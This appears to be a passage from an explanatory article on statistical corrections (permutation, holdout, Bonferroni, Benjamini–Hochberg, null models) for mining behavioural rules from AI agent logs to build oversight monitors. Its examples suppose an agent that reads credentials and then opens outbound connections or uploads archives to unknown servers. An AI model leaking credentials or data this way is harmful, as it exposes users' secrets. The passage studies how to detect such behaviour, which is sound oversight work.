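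Shuffling takes a lot of computing time. A search over 2.9 million candidates with 10,000 shuffles involves 29 billion p-values. FastWY, an earlier program by Terada and colleagues, reduced the work by skipping untestable candidates, but it handled each shuffle separately and stored a list of the records in which each pattern occurs. Westfall-Young light, introduced by Llinares López and colleagues, goes through the patterns once and updates all 10,000 shuffles as it reaches each one. It raises its minimum count as it goes, much as LAMP does, because only the smallest 5% of the shuffles' minimum p-values affect the threshold.

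They compared the two programs on 20 mining tasks with ordinary records and 12 with graphs, after rewriting FastWY in a faster programming language to make the comparison fair. On the 20 ordinary tasks, the new program's advantage was:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 times faster | 6 |
| About 100 times faster | 3 |
| About 10 times faster | 5 |
| FastWY ran out of memory | 6 |

Memory use was similar on the other 14 tasks. On 8 of the 12 graph tasks, the new program used 10 to 100 times less memory. In one search for protein substructures, it took 3.6 hours, while FastWY had not finished after two weeks. The new program needs about one extra byte of memory per record per shuffle, so 1,000 agent runs with 10,000 shuffles would take about 10 megabytes. For collections of that size, the computation required is probably no longer a good reason to avoid the method.

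A harder limitation is that shuffling the outcome shows whether a condition as a whole is related to it, but not whether each part of the condition is needed. Webb's example in *Discovering significant rules* is "if pregnant and a data miner, then oedema" (swelling caused by fluid). Showing that the data miner part is useless would require shuffling who is a data miner while keeping the link between pregnancy and oedema. Testing the pregnancy part would require a different shuffle, and no single shuffle does both. The guarantee also assumes subset pivotality, which means roughly that the p-values of the false candidates are distributed the same way whether or not other candidates are real.

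A related approach is to shuffle the data and repeat the entire search. Hanhijärvi, Puolamäki and Garriga (2009), in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery*, run the mining program on many randomized data sets and compare each rule from the real data with all the rules from the randomized ones. If the program always outputs its 100 best rules, a rule's p-value is the share of all these output rules that score at least as high. The Holm procedure then has to correct only for the 100 rules in the output. This is consistent with Webb's point about counting, because each randomized search also picks its 100 best rules from thousands of candidates, so the p-value already reflects the selection. The method works with any mining program, but its guarantee can fail if the number of rules in the output varies in an unfavorable way, which the paper provides a way to check.

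### Webb's holdout method

The simplest method to add to an existing system is to split the runs in two. The program searches the first part by any method, then tests the rules it found on the second, held-out part. Since the held-out runs weren't used to choose the rules, the correction has to cover only the rules that reach this test. If 100 rules reach it, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0005, whether the search started from 12,480 candidates or 12 billion.

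Webb tested the holdout method and the full Bonferroni correction on 100 random data sets, each with 10,000 records and 100 independent variables. Each search looked for 1,000 rules with up to four conditions. A search without any significance test returned 1,000 false rules on every data set, and so did a search that required an uncorrected p-value of 0.05. The false rules had a confidence of up to 62% for outcomes that occur half the time. With the Bonferroni correction, which had to cover 12 billion candidates, the search found no rules on any data set. Searches with three versions of the holdout method also found none, although a 5% error rate would have allowed false rules on about five data sets.

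Webb then planted real rules in artificial data to see how many the methods would find. In the harder experiment, an event occurred in 80% of the records where four other events were all present, and in 48% of the rest. This produced 83 real rules, some with only part of the set of four events as conditions. The table gives the average number found when the search allowed up to four conditions per rule.

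| Records | Bonferroni on the whole search | Holdout, 100 rules passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 16,000 | 32.3 | 39.0 |
| 64,000 | 82.1 | 82.0 |

With 1,000 records, both methods missed every true rule, even though the full condition held in about 60 records and had a considerable effect. Across all the settings Webb tried in this experiment, about 1% of 24,500 searches accepted any false rules, though those that did usually accepted several related ones.

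The holdout method tends to do better as the number of candidates grows, but it leaves only half the data for each step. In *Discovering significant rules*, Webb counted 16,238 discoveries made with the Bonferroni correction on ten real data sets, mostly of consumer, census and scientific data. The holdout method missed 2,554 of them. Of these, 533 failed the held-out test and the other 2,021 never reached it, mainly because half the data contained too few examples to meet the minimum support.

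Rule 2 could fail at either step, because an even split leaves only about five credentials reads in each half. If the agent opened a connection after three of the five held-out reads, the p-value would be about 0.001, and the rule would pass only if the search had sent at most 48 rules to the held-out test. With two connections, the p-value would be 0.02, and the search could have sent at most two rules. A company need not split the runs evenly, and Webb suggests that a larger held-out part may sometimes be better, but any split would divide the same ten or so credentials reads.

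The two parts must also be independent. Hanhijärvi and colleagues point out that some data, such as a single network, can't easily be split into independent halves. Agent runs are easier to split, but all runs on the same task should go into the same half.

Finally, held-out runs lose their value if developers keep reusing them. Penn Today describes an experiment on pure noise, comparable to data on 20,000 patients with 10,000 genetic or other variables. After researchers reused one held-out set in the usual way, 500 of the variables appeared to predict disease. Developers make the same mistake when they adjust the event definitions after each disappointing test and retest on the same runs. The same researchers built a tool that allows safe reuse, but it is simpler to test once and collect new runs for the next attempt.

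### Rare but dangerous behavior

The main objection to strict control is that it discards rare regularities, which may be the ones that matter in oversight. If a search rejects Rule 2 but confirms that the agent lists the project folder at the start of its runs, the company is protected from flukes but learns nothing useful about security. Webb concedes that the risk of missing real patterns may lead practitioners to question these methods, but argues that users can look at only a few dozen patterns anyway, so they may as well look at the most certain ones. This argument is reasonable for a shop studying its customers but much less convincing for a monitor, because certainty depends heavily on how common a behavior is, and leaking passwords is a serious problem even if an agent does it only once a month.

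The objection is weaker when both the condition and the consequence are rare. Suppose the consequence is "uploads an archive to an unknown server" and occurs in only 5 of the 1,000 runs. If a condition occurs in three runs, all among those five, the p-value is about 0.00000006, well below the Bonferroni threshold. If the consequence instead occurs in 50 runs, a condition that occurs only in those runs must occur in at least five of them to pass. Rule 2 is hard to detect partly because outbound connections are fairly common. A more specific event, such as a connection to a host the agent has never used before, might have made the same behavior detectable.

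#### Collecting targeted runs

The company could treat Rule 2 as a suspicion and collect more data on it. In ordinary use the agent reads credentials in 1% of runs, so ten more reads would take about 1,000 runs. The company could instead give the agent ten tasks that require credentials. It would be testing one rule on the new data instead of 12,480, so a p-value of 0.05 would be enough. If connections occur in 5% of runs generally, three connections in the ten new runs would suffice, since that many would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

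If the agent really opens a connection in half of the runs with a credentials read, this test would confirm the rule 95% of the time. But the 50% comes from a search that tends to select exaggerated figures. If the true share is 19%, the low end of the interval for Rule 2, the test would confirm the rule only 29% of the time, and the company would need more runs. The company also has to choose the tasks carefully, because deployment tasks might require a connection whether or not the agent reads credentials. Still, this is the only reply that produces new evidence about what the agent does, and it takes few resources when developers know how to provoke the event.

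#### Weighting the candidates in advance

The 5% error budget can be divided unequally. Before looking at the runs, a security team could list 100 combinations that worry it and give them half the budget. Each would have a threshold of 0.025 ÷ 100 = 0.00025, which Rule 2 would easily pass if it were on the list. The remaining 12,380 candidates would share the other half, so their threshold would fall from 0.000004 to 0.000002, which would exclude few strong rules. The family-wise error rate stays at 5% because the individual thresholds still add up to 0.05.

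*Layered Critical Values* (Webb, 2008) also uses different thresholds for different parts of the search space, and reports more discoveries with the same strict control. *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (Tran, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2020) lets the user say which patterns are more useful. Once the method accepts a pattern, it ignores the less useful ones and saves the budget for the rest. It found more useful patterns than the standard method on all five real tasks tested. But its guarantee requires the p-values of real and false patterns to be independent, which the paper ensures by using patterns that share no records. Most searches for behavioral rules would break that requirement, for example by considering both "reads credentials" and "reads credentials and edits a file".

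Weighting works well for dangers that the team can name beforehand. It makes unforeseen dangers slightly harder to detect, and finding those was a large part of the reason for mining rules. The team must also fix its list of dangers before seeing the results. If it adds credentials and connections after noticing Rule 2 in the results, the weighted p-value for Rule 2 is no longer valid.

#### Sending the failures to a person

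The program could enforce the rules that pass the strict test and send near misses to a reviewer, for instance all candidates with a p-value up to 0.001. This list would include Rule 2. If no rule were real, it would contain at most about 12 flukes on average, which a person could read in an afternoon. Extending it to p-values of 0.05 would add at most about 600 more, so the reviewer would need another way to sort the list, preferably by how much damage each behavior could do.

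This division matches the advice of Hanhijärvi and colleagues, who recommend controlling the family-wise error rate when even one false positive would be disastrous, as in deciding whether drugs are safe, and the false discovery rate when the aim is to find hypotheses for further study. A rule that automatically blocks an agent's actions is closer to the first case, and a reviewer's reading list is clearly the second. But a reviewer who stops at a p-value of 0.001 would never see a condition that occurred in only two runs, because its p-value can't be below 0.0025 when the consequence occurs in 50.

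#### Writing the rule by hand

A security team can also write a rule such as "after reading credentials, the agent must not contact an unapproved host" without a statistical test. The rule is justified by the severity of a leak, so the two events don't need to be associated. Even if the agent read credentials and opened connections independently, the two would coincide in about one run in 2,000, and such a run could leak a password. Fisher's test can be used to check whether the events are associated, but not to decide whether the agent should ever be allowed to combine them.

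This seems to be the best reply for Rule 2, and the mined rule was useful because it brought the combination to someone's attention. The new rule takes work, because the agent may have had good reasons for the connections in some or all of the five runs, and someone has to read those runs and write the exceptions. It also depends on a person recognizing the danger from the description. A reviewer couldn't do that for Rule 3, which involves an obscure command that happened to coincide with a connection. If the command does send data out, a reviewer can learn this only from more runs or by checking what the command does, because a single run doesn't contain that information, whatever the threshold.

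## How can a search limit the share of false rules among those it accepts?

A search can keep many more real rules if it allows a few false ones than if it tries to avoid every error. It can instead limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false rules among those it accepts. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced this error rate and a procedure that is still the usual way to control it.

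### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

To keep the FDR at or below a level α, such as 5%, a program takes four steps:

1. Calculate a p-value for each of the m candidates and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank i the threshold i × α ÷ m.
3. Find the last p-value on the list that is at or below its threshold.
4. Accept that rule and every rule ranked before it.

The smallest p-value has the same threshold as under the Bonferroni correction, the second smallest has twice that threshold, and so on. Benjamini and Hochberg's example is a trial of two heart attack treatments with 15 comparisons. These are the first six, at a level of 5%.

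| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0033 | 0.0200 |

The remaining nine p-values are also above their thresholds, so the procedure accepts four results. Bonferroni accepts three of them, leaving out the difference in deaths.

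The thresholds come from an estimate of the share of accepted rules that are false. If a search accepts every rule with a p-value up to t, it accepts at most m × t false rules on average. Dividing m × t by the number of accepted rules gives the estimate. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure accepts the longest list for which this estimate is at most α.

Rule 2, the link between reading credentials and opening an outbound connection, had a p-value of 0.0000534 and failed the Bonferroni correction for 12,480 candidates. If that were the 14th-smallest p-value, its Benjamini–Hochberg threshold would be 14 × 0.05 ÷ 12,480 ≈ 0.000056, and the rule would pass. In 13th place, it would narrowly miss the threshold of 0.000052. The search could still accept it there, or in an earlier place, if a rule with a larger p-value met its own threshold. For example, if Rule 2 were tenth and the 30th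 rule had a p-value of 0.0001, the 30th rule would meet its threshold of 0.00012, and the search would accept the first 30 rules.

In exchange, the company gets a weaker guarantee: the share of false rules among those accepted averages at most 5% over many searches. This does not mean that Rule 2 has a 95% chance of being real. Suppose the 13 rules ahead of it all have p-values below one in a billion. Chance is very unlikely to have produced those results, so almost all the risk of error falls on Rule 2. Strong evidence about how the agent commits code would have made it easier to accept a claim about passwords.

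When no candidate rule is real, every accepted rule is false, so the FDR equals the family-wise error rate (FWER). The procedure then accepts one or more rules in at most 5% of searches. Its advantage over Bonferroni grows with the number of real rules.

### Overlapping rules

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests, but rules mined from the same runs are rarely independent. *The control of the false discovery rate in multiple testing under dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended the proof to a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a small p-value for one false candidate must never make small p-values elsewhere less likely. Rules about "stages changes" and "commits" probably meet this condition, because when one is a fluke, the other tends to be one too. But many searches also include opposite rules, such as "if the agent edits a configuration file,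 it runs the tests" and "if it does not edit one, it runs the tests". When a one-sided test gives one of these a small p-value, it gives the other a large one, which breaks the condition.

The procedure can exceed its set FDR level even in the common case of two-sided tests on normally distributed data, where statisticians long believed it was safe. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, gives a counterexample, found by the language model GPT-5.6 Pro, in which the FDR exceeds 1.04% at a level of 1%. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, constructed worse cases. At a level of 5%, the FDR can come arbitrarily close to 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests, and the true maximum may be higher. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under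 Gaussian dependence*, proved an upper limit that does not grow with the number of tests, but at a level of 5% that limit is 41% for two-sided tests and 63% for one-sided tests. These results are only a rough guide to mined rules, because the data in Fisher's test on ten credentials reads are far from normally distributed.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction guarantees the limit under any kind of dependence between the tests. It divides α by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 10 for 12,480 candidates, and then runs the same procedure. To guarantee a false discovery rate of at most 5%, the search therefore runs at a level of about 0.5%. Rule 2 would have to rank 134th or later, instead of 14th or later, to pass on its own p-value.

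Published counts on standard statistical example datasets, none of them from agents, show the loss in accepted results. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) gives the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) counts, and *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2026) gives the Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY) counts. The "closed" versions, from the same two papers, never accept fewer results than the originals.

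| Dataset | Tests | BH | Closed BH | BY | Closed BY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pvalues | 4,289 | 767 | 801 | 129 | 145 |
| van de Vijver | 4,919 | 1,340 | 1,412 | 614 | 677 |
| Golub | 7,128 | 1,249 | 1,275 | 617 | 648 |

On the first dataset, the correction loses five of every six discoveries. That is a lot to lose if the plain procedure usually keeps the false share near its level, as it seems to. In *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, Sun (2026) simulated 10,000 tests, 90% of them on false candidates, at a level of 10%. The false share averaged about 9% with or without a weak correlation between the tests.

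The larger danger is that the false share in a single search can be far from the average. In Sun's simulation, a typical correlation of 0.1 raised the standard deviation of the false share from about 1 percentage point to about 5. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) shuffled the labels in biological datasets, so that any accepted feature was a false discovery, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In more than 95% of the methylation datasets it accepted nothing, as intended. In some of the others it accepted as many as 20% of the features tested, and in metabolite data, where the features are more strongly related, it sometimes accepted about 85%.

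An overseer's 300 accepted rules can all be false if they are versions of the same coincidence. Kanduri and colleagues found that the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction made such large groups of false findings rarer and smaller, while Bonferroni and similar methods had the fewest false findings and the lowest power.

### Experiments with planted rules

Liu, Zhang and Wong used artificial data to compare the main corrections on rules. Each dataset had 2,000 records, 40 attributes and two equally common classes, and each candidate rule predicted a class from a combination of attribute values. They generated 100 datasets per setting and set the permitted error rate at 5%. The three methods were permutation, holdout and direct adjustment, which means Bonferroni when the target is the FWER and Benjamini–Hochberg when it is the FDR.

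In the first experiment the data were random, so every accepted rule was false. Without a correction, the search accepted at least one false rule in every dataset once it included conditions that held in 200 records or fewer. Each of the three corrections kept the share of datasets with any false rule to around 5%, and holdout had the lowest share.

They then planted one rule in each dataset, with a condition that held in 400 records. No correction for the FWER detected the rule when its confidence was 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, but all of them detected it at 70%. The methods differed most at 60%, where the planted rule has a p-value of roughly 0.00001.

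| Method, FWER limited to 5% | Datasets in which it found the planted rule (of 100) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 100, with false rules in every dataset |
| Permutation | Nearly 100 |
| Direct adjustment (Bonferroni) | 44 |
| Holdout | Fewer than 44 |

When the target was the FDR instead, direct adjustment and permutation performed almost equally well, so Liu, Zhang and Wong recommend direct adjustment, which takes much less computation. Holdout again had the lowest power, the lowest FDR and the fewest false rules. They advise against using holdout at all. This advice is more negative than Webb's results would suggest, probably because their searches tested far fewer candidates than Webb's.

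With a planted confidence of 70%, the permutation method accepted a false rule in 50% of the datasets, ten times the permitted rate, though the average was about one false rule per dataset. Liu, Zhang and Wong suspect that this result is a side effect of planting the rule. If 280 of the 400 records covered by the planted rule belong to the predicted class, only 720 of the other 1,600 do, or 45%. Conditions found mainly among those 1,600 records are then linked to the opposite class. This link exists in the data, so whether it counts as a false discovery depends on how the term is defined.

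The definition mattered even more for rules that overlap the planted one, because a single planted rule gave low p-values to many shorter and longer versions of itself. Counting all of these as false would have put every method's FDR close to 100%, so Liu, Zhang and Wong counted an overlapping rule as false only if it still passed after they subtracted the planted rule's effect.

They also mined four real datasets, whose true rules are unknown. On two of them, records of adults and of mushrooms, more than 80% of the rules had p-values below 10⁻¹², and the three corrections for the FWER accepted similar numbers of rules. On "hypo", a medical dataset, more than 30% of the rules had p-values between 0.000001 and 0.01. Permutation accepted about half of these, and the other two corrections accepted none. For the FDR, direct adjustment and permutation accepted similar numbers of rules on all four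 datasets, while holdout accepted far fewer on "hypo" and on "german", a set of 1,000 credit records.

They tested 13,064 rules on the "german" dataset and published counts of those that predict good credit with a confidence of at least 75%. The Bonferroni and permutation thresholds are theirs, and the other figures follow from their counts.

| Method at 5% | p-value threshold | Accepted rules with confidence of at least 75% |
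|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.0000038 | 1,332 to 1,765 |
| Permutation, FWER | 0.000018 | 1,765 to 2,300 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | At least 0.0156 | At least 4,086 |

A minimum confidence would be a poor substitute for any of these. A minimum of 85% accepts 834 rules with p-values above 0.0001, and a minimum of 90% rejects 247 rules with p-values below 0.000001.

### The effect of redundant rules

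A thousand credit records are unlikely to contain 4,086 separate facts about who repays a loan, so many of the accepted rules must be nearly the same. This overlap changes what the share of false rules means.

Suppose a search that aims for a false share of at most 10% accepts 100 rules. Ninety are restatements of one true rule, such as "if the agent edits code, it runs the tests" with various harmless conditions added, and the other ten are false. The false share is 10%, as intended. If an engineer then merges the restatements, one true rule and ten false ones remain, and the false share rises to 10 out of 11, or 91%.

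The restatements also helped the false rules get accepted, because they raised the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold. With 100 accepted rules, the threshold is 100 × 0.1 ÷ 12,480 ≈ 0.0008, and ten rules could fall below it by chance alone. With 11 accepted rules, it would have been about 0.00009, and only about one rule could be expected to fall below it by chance. When a log records the same habit under several names, every other rule can therefore become easier to accept.

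Merging redundant rules can also lower the false share. If the list had contained 90 separate true rules and ten restatements of one fluke, merging would have reduced the share from 10% to 1 in 91, about 1%. Readers cannot tell from the published FDR level which case applies.

### Filtering the list afterwards

Merging is a filter, a procedure that drops some of the accepted rules. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov, 2018) explains why a filter can void the guarantee. The FDR is an average over the whole list, and a filter may remove true rules more often than false ones. In the paper's example, a search accepts six hypotheses arranged in a tree, one of them false. Keeping only the most specific ones leaves three, including the false one, so the false share rises from 1/6 to 1/3.

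A security team that reads only the accepted rules about credentials is also filtering. If Rule 2 is the only such rule, the share of false rules in what the team reads is either 0% or 100%, whatever the level for the full list. An FWER guarantee still holds after filtering, because if the full list contains no false rules, neither does any part of it.

Katsevich and colleagues restore the FDR guarantee with a procedure called Focused BH, which applies the filter before it chooses the threshold. For each possible threshold t, it takes the rules with p-values up to t, filters them and calculates

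estimated false share = m × t ÷ number of rules left after filtering

The procedure then picks the largest threshold t whose estimate is within the permitted level. In the example with 90 restatements, a threshold of 0.0008 gives an estimate of about 10 ÷ 11, or 91%, which is far too high, so the procedure has to lower the threshold. If only restatements remain at 0.000008, merging them leaves one rule, and the estimate is 12,480 × 0.000008 ÷ 1 ≈ 10%. The program would then accept the one true rule and none of the false ones.

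The company must choose the filter before it sees the results. For positively dependent p-values, the proof also requires that lower p-values or a longer list never reduce the number of rules left after filtering. Keeping one rule from each group meets this requirement if the groups are fixed in advance. Keeping only the most specific rules may not meet it, because if the search has accepted one rule with condition A and another with condition B, adding a rule with the condition "A and B" removes two rules and adds one. Katsevich and colleagues prove that Focused BH still works with such a filter if the p-values are independent, and offer a stricter version for other cases.

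Focused BH can only accept rules that the ordinary procedure would also accept, so it has less power. *Leveraging the group structure of hypotheses for more powerful multiple testing* (Bogomolov and Nandi, 2025) recovers some of that power by giving each group a weight. In the simplest case, with equal groups, the weight is an estimate of the share of false candidates in the group, based on its large p-values. For example, suppose nine of 40 candidate rules about credentials have p-values above 0.5. The p-values of false candidates should fall above and below 0.5 about equally often, so the estimate is (1 + 9) ÷ (40 × 0.5) = 0.5. The program multiplies the group's p-values by 0.5, which makes its rules easier to accept. The proof requires independent p-values, although the method also worked under some dependence in simulations.

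A company may also want to choose which rules to keep after reading them. Xu and colleagues provide procedures that use e-values, an alternative to p-values, to produce many possible lists of rules at once. The FDR guarantee holds for whichever of these lists the company picks, but not for other lists.

### Automatic blocking or human review

Like Hanhijärvi and colleagues, Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the FWER when a single error could invalidate the conclusion, and the FDR when screening results that a second phase will check. Liu, Zhang and Wong prefer the FDR for rule mining because they regard mining as exploratory. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the FDR for finding patterns in the behavior of large generative models.

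If a search at an FDR of 5% returns 200 rules for human review, about ten may be false. At ten minutes per rule, the reviewer would spend less than two hours on those ten, and the other 190 might include several that Bonferroni would have missed. The FDR also suits an overall judgment based on many rules, such as whether an update has changed how an agent works, since a few errors would not alter the answer.

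If rules will block actions automatically, the search should control the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of accepting even one false rule, rather than the false discovery rate (FDR). Each rule acts separately, so ten false rules in a list of 200 could each stop legitimate work whenever their conditions arise. The FDR also gives every rule the same weight, so a list with 19 true rules about file names and one false rule that blocks deployments has a false share of only 5%.

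A company could first accept a list of rules under the FDR and have a person remove those that don't matter. It could then collect new runs and test the remaining rules under the FWER before any of them may block an action. If 14 rules reach this stage, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.0036. In ten new runs with a credentials read, Rule 2 would need an outbound connection in at least four runs to pass, compared with three if it were the only rule tested. If the agent's true rate of opening a connection in such runs is 50%, Rule 2 would pass 83% of the time.

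## What should count as chance in data made of agent runs?

The corrections for multiple testing all start from p-values, and a p-value is only as reliable as its null model. Fisher's exact test treats 1,000 runs as interchangeable, like cards in a shuffled deck. Agent runs break this assumption in at least three ways. Steps within a run depend on each other, because the agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Repeated runs of one task can be near-copies. Tasks also differ, so deploying a website and writing documentation require different tools whatever the agent's habits are. These problems can make a p-value wrong by a factor of a billion, far more than any correction for 12,480 candidates can make up for.

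### Fifty tasks with twenty runs each

Suppose a company's 1,000 runs come from 50 tasks, each of which the agent attempted 20 times. In two tasks the agent always unpacks an archive, and in five it always changes file permissions. One task involves both. A search then considers the rule "if the agent unpacks an archive, it changes file permissions". (The figures are invented.)

| Unit | Total | Archive | Permissions | Both | Expected if independent | Fisher's p-value |
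|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 40 | 100 | 20 | 4 | 0.00000000004 |
| Tasks | 50 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.19 |

The rule easily passes the Bonferroni threshold of 0.000004 if each run counts as a separate observation, but if each task counts as one observation, the evidence for the rule is a single coincidence that the company recorded 20 times.

The right unit depends on which tasks the monitor will watch. If the company only gives the agent these 50 tasks, more runs will confirm the association, and the run is a reasonable unit. But most companies want rules that hold on new tasks, and for that purpose this company has seen only two tasks with an archive.

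Real runs of a task are rarely exact copies. Statisticians measure how alike they are with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks and 1 if they are identical. With N runs and m runs per task, the evidence about an association between events A and B is worth roughly

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ(A) × ρ(B))

independent runs. If both correlations are 0.5, the 1,000 runs are worth about 174. If either event is unrelated to the task, its correlation is zero and all 1,000 runs count, so repetition does harm only when both events cluster by task.

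A program can also estimate the p-value without the formula by shuffling whole tasks. It keeps each task's 20 permission results together as a block and assigns the 50 blocks to tasks at random. In 19% of these shuffles, at least one block with permission changes lands on a task with an archive, which matches the p-value in the table.

### Five ways to randomize runs

Shuffling blocks is one of many possible randomizations. Each keeps some features of the data and destroys others, so a small p-value means only that the kept features do not explain the rule. The examples in the table are again for a coding agent.

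| Randomization | Keeps | Destroys | Tests well | Would wrongly approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle outcomes (pass or fail) across all runs | The events in each run and the total number of failures | Every link between events and outcomes | "If the agent skips the tests, the run fails", with one run per task and equally hard tasks | "If the agent queries a database, the run fails", when database tasks are simply harder |
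| Shuffle outcomes within each task | Also the number of failures per task | Links between events and outcomes among runs of the same task | "If the agent skips the tests, the run fails", when tasks differ in difficulty | "If the agent opens the help page, the run fails", when an older version of the agent did both more often |
| Reorder events inside each run | Which events each run contains, and how often | Their order | "The agent searches the code before it edits" | "Whenever the agent lists the project folder, it later commits", when listing simply comes early and committing late |
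| Exchange event streams between runs | The timing inside each stream | Links between two streams of the same run | "Whenever the server returns an error, the agent retries within three steps" | "Whenever the agent reads the release notes, it restarts a server", when both belong to deployment tasks |
| Swap entries in the table of runs and events | The number of different events per run and the number of runs per event | Which events occur together | "If the agent opens the build log, it edits a build script", when some runs are much longer than others | "If the agent edits a style sheet, it compresses an image", when both belong to web-design tasks |

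A drawback of shuffling outcomes within tasks is that a task contributes no evidence about a behavior unless its runs differ in that behavior. If the agent skips the tests in every run of one task and in no run of another, neither task has both kinds of run to compare.

Swap randomization accounts for the links that long runs create between unrelated events. Suppose half the runs are short and contain any given event 10% of the time, while the other half are long and contain it 50% of the time. Two unrelated events then each occur in 30% of all runs, but they occur together in 13% of runs rather than the 9% expected under independence, a lift of 1.44. A swap takes one run that contains "edit" but not "search" and another that contains "search" but not "edit", and exchanges the two entries. This preserves the number of events in each run and the number of runs that contain each event. After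 many swaps, the long runs still contain more events, so the link they create also appears in the randomized data.

The bootstrap, which resamples whole runs with replacement, leaves the dependence between the two sides of a rule intact, as Hanhijärvi and colleagues point out. The company can use it to estimate how precisely it has measured an association. It does not produce data in which the association is absent, so it is not such a randomization, though it is sometimes mistaken for one.

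*Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* (Syed, 2026) tested the exchange of streams on data from 3,442 surgical patients. It paired each patient's heart rate and blood pressure with the record of drug and ventilator changes from another patient's operation, so no real link between the two could remain. Six of 12 methods for finding links still declared an average of 11 to 18 of their 19 to 29 relations significant, when a 5% error rate would allow one or two. These results concern patients, but agent runs also have two streams that follow a common schedule, since the agent's actions and its tools' responses both change as a task moves from exploring to finishing.

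Syed then corrected each method by subtracting the average result on exchanged records. On newly exchanged records, none of the 12 corrected methods accepted any relations. But when Syed instead moved each patient's own drug and ventilator changes to random times, nine of them accepted between 2 and 16 false relations. A method can therefore pass a check against one kind of chance and fail a check against another. One possible reason is that exchanged records keep the usual schedule of an operation, so the correction subtracts an effect that randomly timed records don't have.

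### Null models for sequences

Rules about order need a null model for whole sequences. The simplest comes from Low-Kam, Raïssi and colleagues, in *Mining Statistically Significant Sequential Patterns* (2013), who used it to look for unexpected strategies in recorded games of StarCraft 2. It assumes that each event occurs independently at each step with its overall frequency. Under this model, longer sequences are much more likely to contain a given pattern by chance. If "search" and "edit" each occur at 5% of steps, a search would be followed at some point by an edit in 9% of ten-step runs and 81% of 60-step runs.

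This model accounts for length, but real agents constantly violate it. An agent that has just edited a file is more likely to run the tests next, so the model will count almost any habit as unexpected. According to *SPEck* (Jenkins, Walzer-Goldfeld and Riondato, 2022), Low-Kam and colleagues also correct only for the patterns that turned out to be frequent. Webb criticized the same mistake in STUCCO.

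Tonon and Vandin, in *Permutation Strategies for Mining Significant Sequential Patterns* (2019), randomize the recorded sequences instead. One strategy swaps events between any two positions in the data, which preserves the length of each sequence and the total count of each event. The other reorders the events within each sequence. For example, if the runs are "search, edit, test" and "search, commit", swapping could produce "commit, search, search" and "edit, test", while reordering could produce "test, search, edit" and "commit, search".

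Tonon and Vandin applied both strategies to the same five datasets, none of which came from agents. They used Westfall–Young permutation to limit the family-wise error rate to 5%.

| Dataset | Frequent patterns | Significant with swapping | Significant with reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-language utterances | 518 | 518 | 457 |
| Visits to a World Cup website | 182 | 181 | 142 |
| Sentences of the Bible | 174 | 120 | 121 |
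| Journeys of shared bicycles | 163 | 37 | 31 |
| Sentences of Hobbes's *Leviathan* | 225 | 87 | 100 |

On the sign-language data, every frequent pattern tested as significant under swapping. Tonon and Vandin explain that no sign occurs twice in any of these utterances, but swapping creates many repetitions. The randomized data therefore differ so much from real utterances that every frequent pattern appears significant. Reordering, meanwhile, can never detect a pattern that consists of one event repeated.

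Agent logs have similar restrictions. Suppose an agent submits its answer exactly once per run. If a program swaps steps between runs of equal length, more than a third of the shuffled runs will contain no submission and others will contain several. "The agent searches and later submits" may then look like a discovery, although the software forces every run to end with a submission.

Jenkins and colleagues offer a null model that fixes this. It preserves the total count of each event and the number of sequences that contain it. If each of 1,000 runs contains one submission, every shuffled run also contains exactly one, though its position is random and it can still come first. They propose another model for data in which several events can share a step, as when an agent calls two tools at once. That model preserves the total number of those events in each sequence.

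They also warn against comparing results across null models, because "significant" means something different under each model. The counts in the table therefore do not show that reordering is stricter than swapping, even where fewer patterns are significant under reordering. Reordering is needed to check whether an agent tests before it commits, but checking whether it tends to do both in the same run requires a model that moves events between runs.

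Random variation in the shuffling can also affect the result. Jenkins and colleagues ran one search of the Bible data five times with identical settings. Three searches found 786 or 787 significant patterns and two found none, so an overseer who ran the search only once could have concluded that the data contained no regularities. The p-values were estimated from 10,000 random datasets, so none could be smaller than 1 in 10,001. In the two empty searches, the corrected threshold had fallen so low that no pattern could pass. Using more random datasets should make empty searches rarer.

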